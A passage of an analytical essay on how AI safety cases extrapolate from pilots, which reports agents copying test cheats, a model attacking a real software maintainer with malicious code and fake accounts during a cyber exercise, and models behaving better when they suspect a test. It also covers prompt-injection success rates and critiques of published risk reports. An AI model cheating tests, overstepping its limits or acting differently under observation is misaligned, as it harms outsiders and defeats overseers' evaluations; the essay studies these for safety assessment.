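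Copying can't explain all of the cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents under study, so most of the first 11% had not seen a cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, but none cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem. If the 2% figure includes those agents, it exaggerates the difference between neighbours and other agents.

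More sessions with isolated agents would have measured the 7% very accurately but provided no evidence of the 94%. The developer would need to run teams of agents as they will run after release, plant a failure in some of them and count how many agents repeat it. It should then treat each team as roughly one observation.

Vaid notes that most of these laboratory experiments began with a planted cheat, so they don't show how often a first cheat would arise in real use. Models also differ in whether they copy a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which puts its cheating rate in that situation below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. For models that do copy, catching cheats may not be enough to stop them from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still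 cheated.

### Behaviour that depends on being observed

In the exercise that led to AISI's July incident, models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model, which had described its targets as simulated, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

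A developer can't assume that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known the situation was real and not a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined this by replaying the run in which it attacked, using simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

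The team then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic built similar scenarios after its own incidents. The table gives results for the four Claude models in both sets. AISI counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
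|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 did worst on both tests, and the two newer models did much better. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The gap between 1% and 31% for Opus 5 is also a reason not to read either figure as a deployment rate. The two figures count different things, and Anthropic's automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour.

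A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it would be in use, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so a pilot can understate or overstate the risk. In Anthropic's scenario, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that the infrastructure or the people were not real. In 89% of AISI's runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and in 32% it tried to deliver malicious code. Nobody knows how it would have acted if it had believed the results were real.

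The dangerous case for a pilot is a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an assistant never fails when it suspects a test and fails once in 1,000 sessions when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten pilot sessions, it will fail about once in 10,000 pilot sessions, so the pilot will probably record no failures. If the suspicion disappears after release, the failure rate will rise to one in 1,000, a selection ratio of about 10. If the assistant always suspected a test during the pilot, no number of pilot sessions would reveal the problem.

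A developer can test whether evaluation awareness affects failure rates by randomly varying the signs that a session is a test and comparing the results. Sorting sessions afterwards by whether the model voiced suspicion gives weaker evidence, because the situations that look most like tests may also be the most dangerous. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that published evidence usually doesn't measure this effect. For example, Anthropic reported that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but said little about how the choices changed.

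Pilots with real users have an advantage over laboratory tests here, since people doing their own errands leave few signs of an experiment. A developer can easily lose that advantage by giving volunteers scripted tasks or dummy bank accounts. Realism is not a complete remedy, since Mythos 5 attacked real people on the real internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits provided evidence about the situations they covered, but those had never included one like this, a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since added such exercises.

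### Attackers who arrive after release

Volunteers are unlikely to attack the product they are testing, and outsiders have little reason to attack one that only 100 people use. After release, some people will look for the requests or web pages most likely to make the assistant fail, and they will repeat whatever works. This shifts the operational profile towards the system's weakest points, even though the system itself is unchanged.

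Suppose that attackers target one session in 1,000 and that 11.2% of attacks on the assistant succeed, as in Anthropic's tests of its browser extension with the new defences. About 3,360 attacks would then succeed after release. At the same rate of attack, the pilot would have included about three attacks, with a 70% chance that all three failed. If news of the successes spreads and attackers target one session in 100, the number of successful attacks after release rises to 33,600. No sample taken before release can estimate the share of sessions that attackers will target, because it depends partly on how well the attacks work.

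In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft said it had stress-tested the bot and run user studies with varied groups, but had overlooked the weakness that a coordinated group exploited. The company already had a similar chatbot with about 40 million users in China, so it had plenty of data on ordinary conversation. That data showed that people enjoyed talking to such a bot, and this was still true of most people after Tay failed.

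A developer learns more by paying skilled attackers to test the system before release than by recruiting more ordinary volunteers. The attackers' success rate indicates how vulnerable the system is to the attacks they thought of. The safety case needs a separate assumption about how many attacks will come, which the developer should revise as soon as real attacks appear.

### Updates after the pilot

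The withdrawn version of GPT-4o updated a product that hundreds of millions of people already used. OpenAI had combined several changes, including the new feedback signal and improvements to memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither years of use of the earlier versions nor separate tests of each change could have revealed this effect.

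Changing the wording of a model's instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing its training. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. A developer that edits its system prompt after the pilot may therefore need new evidence, even if it doesn't change the model.

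Sometimes a developer compares two versions of a model and the difference is too small to interpret. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for stopping and accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. At the time, the company had only weak evidence that the tasks helped and some sign that they made the model lazy. Based on later experiments, it now considers removing them a mistake.

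More data from the new version can help show whether an update has raised the failure rate, but a developer needs a lot of it when failures are rare. A developer would need about 23,500 sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 sessions to two, using a conventional 5% significance test. With 3,000 sessions of each, the test would usually miss this doubling. The comparison would be more sensitive if the developer ran both versions on the same requests and counted warning signs that occur more often than serious failures, such as payments that the user had to correct, provided that those signs rise and fall with serious failures.

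## How have published AI safety cases stated and defended such claims?

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses evidence from a few employees, audits or transcripts, rather than product pilots, to draw conclusions about everything its models might do. This is the same kind of inference as extrapolating from a pilot, and outside reviewers have examined it in detail.

The first report, from summer 2025, was about sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that the same would be true of later models within a stated scope. The claim about later models extrapolates from two known models to models that nobody had yet tested. Anthropic removed some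 passages from the public version but showed them to METR, which thought the removals were justified on balance.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk and gave the lowest rating, a plain "very low", to automated research and development. The concern is that AI could speed up a field enough to upset the balance of power or give new technology to AI systems with dangerous goals. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields and argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating AI research.

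Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. The designer of a second suite had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement across its models. The pace seemed fairly steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in that estimate.

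The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. Respondents judged whether the model, with better tools and supporting software, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought it did. Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. The report gave no uncertainty interval for the survey result and no probability for "very low".

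Anthropic didn't choose the 16 people it surveyed at random, but it tried to avoid the bias of earlier surveys, which had focused on "superusers", by including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. The median estimate of how much the model raised respondents' productivity was 100%, lower than in the earlier surveys.

Whether this made the sample better depends on the question. Ordinary users are the right people to ask about the average effect on productivity. But the safety claim concerned the most that anyone could get out of the model with three months of improvements, and superusers may be better judges of that. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR is especially sceptical of answers about a model's upper limits from people who haven't used it much.

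### What would 0 of 16 allow?

If Anthropic had drawn its 16 respondents at random from all its technical staff, the exact binomial bound for 0 of 16 would be 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or 17%. So with 95% confidence, at most 17% of technical staff would have said the model would probably reach the threshold.

This limits how common an opinion is among staff, but not the probability that the opinion is correct, because all 16 people were judging the same model. If Opus 4.6 could have replaced an entry-level researcher, all 16 would have been wrong together, so their answers are not equivalent to 16 separate trials of the model without a failure. Their answers are even less direct evidence about catastrophe, because a model could replace a junior researcher without causing one, and could perhaps help to cause one without replacing anybody.

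The survey says surprisingly little even about opinion, because the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the probability at 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a million. If 17% of staff were certain that the model would reach the threshold and everyone else was just under 50%, the average probability among staff would be

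0.17 · 100% + 0.83 · 50% ≈ 59%

and a random survey would still have a 5% chance of finding 16 people who all chose the lowest answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" and asking more people. The same calculation shows how much each change would help if everyone again chose the lowest answer.

| Respondents | Lowest answer available | Upper limit on the average probability among staff |
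|---|---|---|
| 16 | Below 50% | 59% |
| 160 | Below 50% | 51% |
| 16 | Below 1% | 18% |
| 160 | Below 1% | 2.8% |

With the original question, surveying ten times as many people would hardly have mattered.

### How METR graded the argument

METR sorted its objections by severity and found no critical issues, meaning ones that would probably make it disagree with a report's main conclusion. Significant issues add real uncertainty to a claim, while minor issues are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

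| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "below 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| The report doesn't argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| The report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
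| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |

The calculation above supports METR's order of priorities, in which the sample size of 16 is a minor problem. A larger sample also wouldn't resolve the second objection, which METR based on its own trials of AI and programmers' productivity. In one of these, from 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues found that experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. If staff share a misjudgement like that, surveying more of them would measure it more precisely but not correct it.

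Anthropic followed up individually with the five of the 16 who had first given an answer other than "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Both explanations are plausible, and METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

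Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had also misread the question. Checking only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. The same thing can happen in a pilot when a senior reviewer re-examines every session marked as a failure but none of those marked as clean. This removes false alarms without finding missed failures, so the failure count can only go down. The volunteers' developer should also have someone re-read a random selection of the clean logs.

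One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a miscount and proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen had put the probability below 50% after follow-up.

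With so few respondents, one missing answer can change the bound considerably. Leaving that person out gives 0 of 15 and a bound of 18%, while counting them as a "yes" gives 1 of 16 and a bound of 26%. Taking all five first answers at face value gives 5 of 16 and a bound of 55%. Readers couldn't have worked out any of these alternatives from the published "none" alone. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

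### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had been using the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. In grading the individual steps, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to make the risk low. Progress might still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

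The outside evidence is also limited because most of it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide on release. Months of public use without an incident can help assess a model that is already out, but a developer at the end of a pilot has to justify release without that evidence. The absence of public reports is also informative only if people would notice and report a problem, though a model that had taken over a whole field of research would be hard to miss.

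### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, covered models up to 15 July. By then, the question for automated research was how much AI had already sped up the company's own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's answer. In the public version, Anthropic said research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two.

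The public wording made an estimate read like an upper bound. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that, by METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version put the acceleration at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The estimate is so close to the cutoff that, with even a little uncertainty, the true value could easily be on either side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

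METR also made its own estimate, and this one included an interval. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. With other developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4.

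The lower end of the 95% interval is well above some of the estimates that other reasonable choices produced. Like the pilot's bound, the interval covers chance variation under one set of assumptions. In its broader overall judgement, METR thought the rate was around twice the historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since the report is about the dangers of rapid AI development. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, so the public knows what kinds are missing.

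### Words in place of probabilities

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating for harm from misaligned models to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review of the draft by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages and documents. The review also criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published the criticism.

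Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its misalignment argument into numbered claims, with headings that use words such as "unlikely" and "low". One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". The report supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. According to their headings, two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely".

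Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each of four pieces of evidence cuts those odds to a third. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depend on the same tests and a misaligned model could recognise those tests, they are worth little more than one, and the probability is about 25%. The report lists undetected evaluation awareness among its limitations. In March, METR (2026) had already identified evaluation awareness as its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

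In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) replied for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

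Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the pilot's case, the equivalent error would be for a reader of the public version to assume too high a grader sensitivity, and so too low a bound, with no way to know. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it did neither.

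### 133 million exchanges without filters

Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

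In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. They therefore belonged to the uncovered share, and no amount of evidence about the ordinary product would have revealed them. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message a person had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk,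 partly because most of the conversations were short.

Only the 30 random transcripts are a statistical sample. If staff drew them from the 378 flagged tests and found nothing concerning, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 34 of the 378 were concerning. This bound doesn't apply to the exchanges the scan didn't flag, which were nearly all of them.

For those, everything depends on the scan's sensitivity. Let *s* be the chance that the scan flags a real case of misuse and that staff then recognise it. If there were *M* such cases, and the scan missed them independently of one another, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *s*)^*M*. This is the formula for a pilot without failures, with the sensitivity in place of the failure rate and the number of cases in place of the number of sessions. Setting it to 5% gives the largest number of cases that the result leaves room for:

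*M* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*)

| Share of misuse that the review would catch | Cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

A sensitive scan of every exchange can give a far stronger result than any sample. Anthropic would have to read about four million random exchanges, and find no misuse, to put an upper bound of 100 on the number of misuse exchanges among the 133 million. It could instead test the scan by planting 59 realistic misuse conversations. If the scan caught them all, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of conversations of that kind.

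The Next Web mentions neither a test with planted conversations nor a random sample of the unflagged exchanges. Without a figure for *s*, finding no misuse puts no bound on its rate. Misses might also be correlated, since someone who can word one dangerous question innocently would probably do it every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated search of other transcripts had already missed a set containing a real incident.

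A clean result wouldn't have shown that the filters are unnecessary for the public either, because the exchanges came from people hired by outside companies to rate answers. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got such a job, but few would have known there was a reason to try. The company did conclude that other, similar gaps are more likely than it had thought. That conclusion is sensible, and it would be equally sensible for a developer who finds that its pilot logs had been missing a class of sessions.

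### A misuse case with numbers in it

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make a quantitative argument about misuse. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer measures how much effort this takes. The developer enters that measurement into an "uplift model", which estimates how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do with the assistant's help. The developer repeats the measurement after release so that it can respond if someone finds an easier way past the safeguards.

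As an invented example, suppose ten testers each spend 40 hours trying to break the safeguards and all fail. By the exact binomial bound, up to 26% of equally skilled and patient attackers might still succeed. If 500 people a year make a serious attempt, up to 130 get through. If one in 10,000 of those goes on to cause a catastrophe they could not have caused without the assistant, the expected number is 130/10,000, or 0.013 catastrophes a year.

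The ten testers are a small, selected sample of attackers, with the same problems as the volunteers. The other two inputs, the 500 and the one in 10,000, are expert guesses rather than estimates from a sample, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. The result looks much more precise than "very low" but may be no more accurate.

A calculation is still more useful to a critic than a phrase, because the critic can change its inputs. A reader who thinks that 5,000 people would try can put in that number and get 0.13 a year, and a developer who disagrees has to say why.

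### Adding up doubts

A safety case usually depends on several premises all being true, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to quantify that doubt, using the example of an argument that a model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks.

The basic rule comes from probability theory. If the premises together guarantee the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, however the premises are related:

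doubt about the conclusion ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

The claim in the running example was that at most 6.6% of the 30 million sessions will end in a serious failure. One premise is about how representative the pilot is. The unqualified premise "the pilot is representative" is almost certainly false, so its doubt would be close to 100% and the sum of the doubts would be useless. The developer needs a weaker premise that it can defend, such as a selection ratio of at most 10. The doubts below are invented.

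| Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The pilot wasn't unusually lucky | 5% |
| One user's sessions have a similarity of at most 0.1 | 10% |
| Reviewers detect at least 80% of failures | 5% |
| The pilot is representative to within a selection ratio of 10 | 15% |
| At most 2% of the release is of a kind that couldn't enter the pilot | 5% |
| The released system behaves as it did in the pilot | 5% |
| Sum | 45% |

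The developer can therefore be at least 55% confident in the claim, well below the 95% attached to the original bound. If the premises were independent, the chance that all six are true would be about 62%. The first row simplifies by treating a 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability.

A much larger pilot with the same kind of volunteers could remove most of the first 5% but would not reduce the other 40%. The sum is also pessimistic, because the claim might well be true even if a premise is false, for example if the selection ratio is 20 but the assistant hardly ever fails.

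Under the same rule, the staff survey couldn't support a rating of "very low". An answer of "below 50%" allows nearly 50% doubt about the first premise, even before considering whether AI research is a good proxy for other fields.

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify numerical estimates of confidence, and the figures in the table would be easy to challenge. They thought trying to quantify confidence could still improve a safety case. It also helps a developer decide which doubt to investigate first, which here would be the selection ratio.

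### A margin for what the assessment missed

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty in three places:

- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
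- the assessment itself, including tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
- the safeguards, which people may get round or switch off

Anthropic's reports contain an example of each. METR found that its models were improving faster than before, Anthropic later revised a February rating, and an internal setting had disabled the biological filters for eleven months.

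The code doesn't say how large the margin should be. For a pilot, the developer could express it as how much extra selection the claim can withstand. Suppose the developer that ran the pilot with volunteers believes the selection ratio is 2 and leaves the uncovered sessions out of the release. With a limit of 1%, it has almost no margin, because the claim fails at a ratio of 2.1. With a limit of 2%, the claim would hold up to a ratio of about 4.2.

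A developer could also set the margin by multiplying the new bound by the largest error in its earlier assessments. If the next error is of the same kind as the previous *n*, the chance that it will be the largest so far is 1/(*n* + 1). A margin based on five earlier releases would therefore be too small one time in six, and it would take 19 releases to reduce that to one in 20. Few AI developers have a record that long, and their older releases may be a poor guide to the next one.

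### A model statement

For the running example, a statement that names its assumptions might read as follows.

> We claim that at most 6.6% of the first 30 million sessions of version 1.0, or about 1.97 million, will end in a serious failure, as defined in writing before the pilot. This is an upper bound, not a forecast. One hundred volunteers completed 30 sessions each with version 1.0, and reviewers read all 3,000 logs and found no serious failure. We fixed the number of sessions in advance and have run no other pilot of this version. We assume that the similarity between one user's sessions is at most 0.1, based on failures in an earlier product, and that different users' sessions don't affect one another, since the assistant has no shared memory. We also assume that reviewers detect at least 80% of serious failures, because they caught 80% of the failures we planted and we assume that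 real ones are no harder to spot. We judge, mainly from how seldom the volunteers made payments, that failing sessions are at most ten times rarer in the pilot than in the release, relative to other sessions. If the true ratio is 18, the bound rises to 10%. We assume that at most 2% of sessions will be of a kind that couldn't have entered the pilot, such as sessions in Turkish, and that all of these could fail. We also assume, but have not measured in the pilot, that the assistant doesn't behave better when it suspects a test. The claim excludes deliberate attacks, which a separate argument covers, and another argument covers the worst harm that a single failure could do. The bound's 95% confidence level allows only for chance in which sessions entered the pilot. Counting our doubts about the other premises, we are at least 55% confident in the claim. An outside evaluator has read the full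 logs, including the parts we withhold from the public, and can publish its conclusions without our consent. The claim lapses if we change the underlying model, the system prompt, the assistant's permissions or the payment block, or if we open the release to a group of users not described here.
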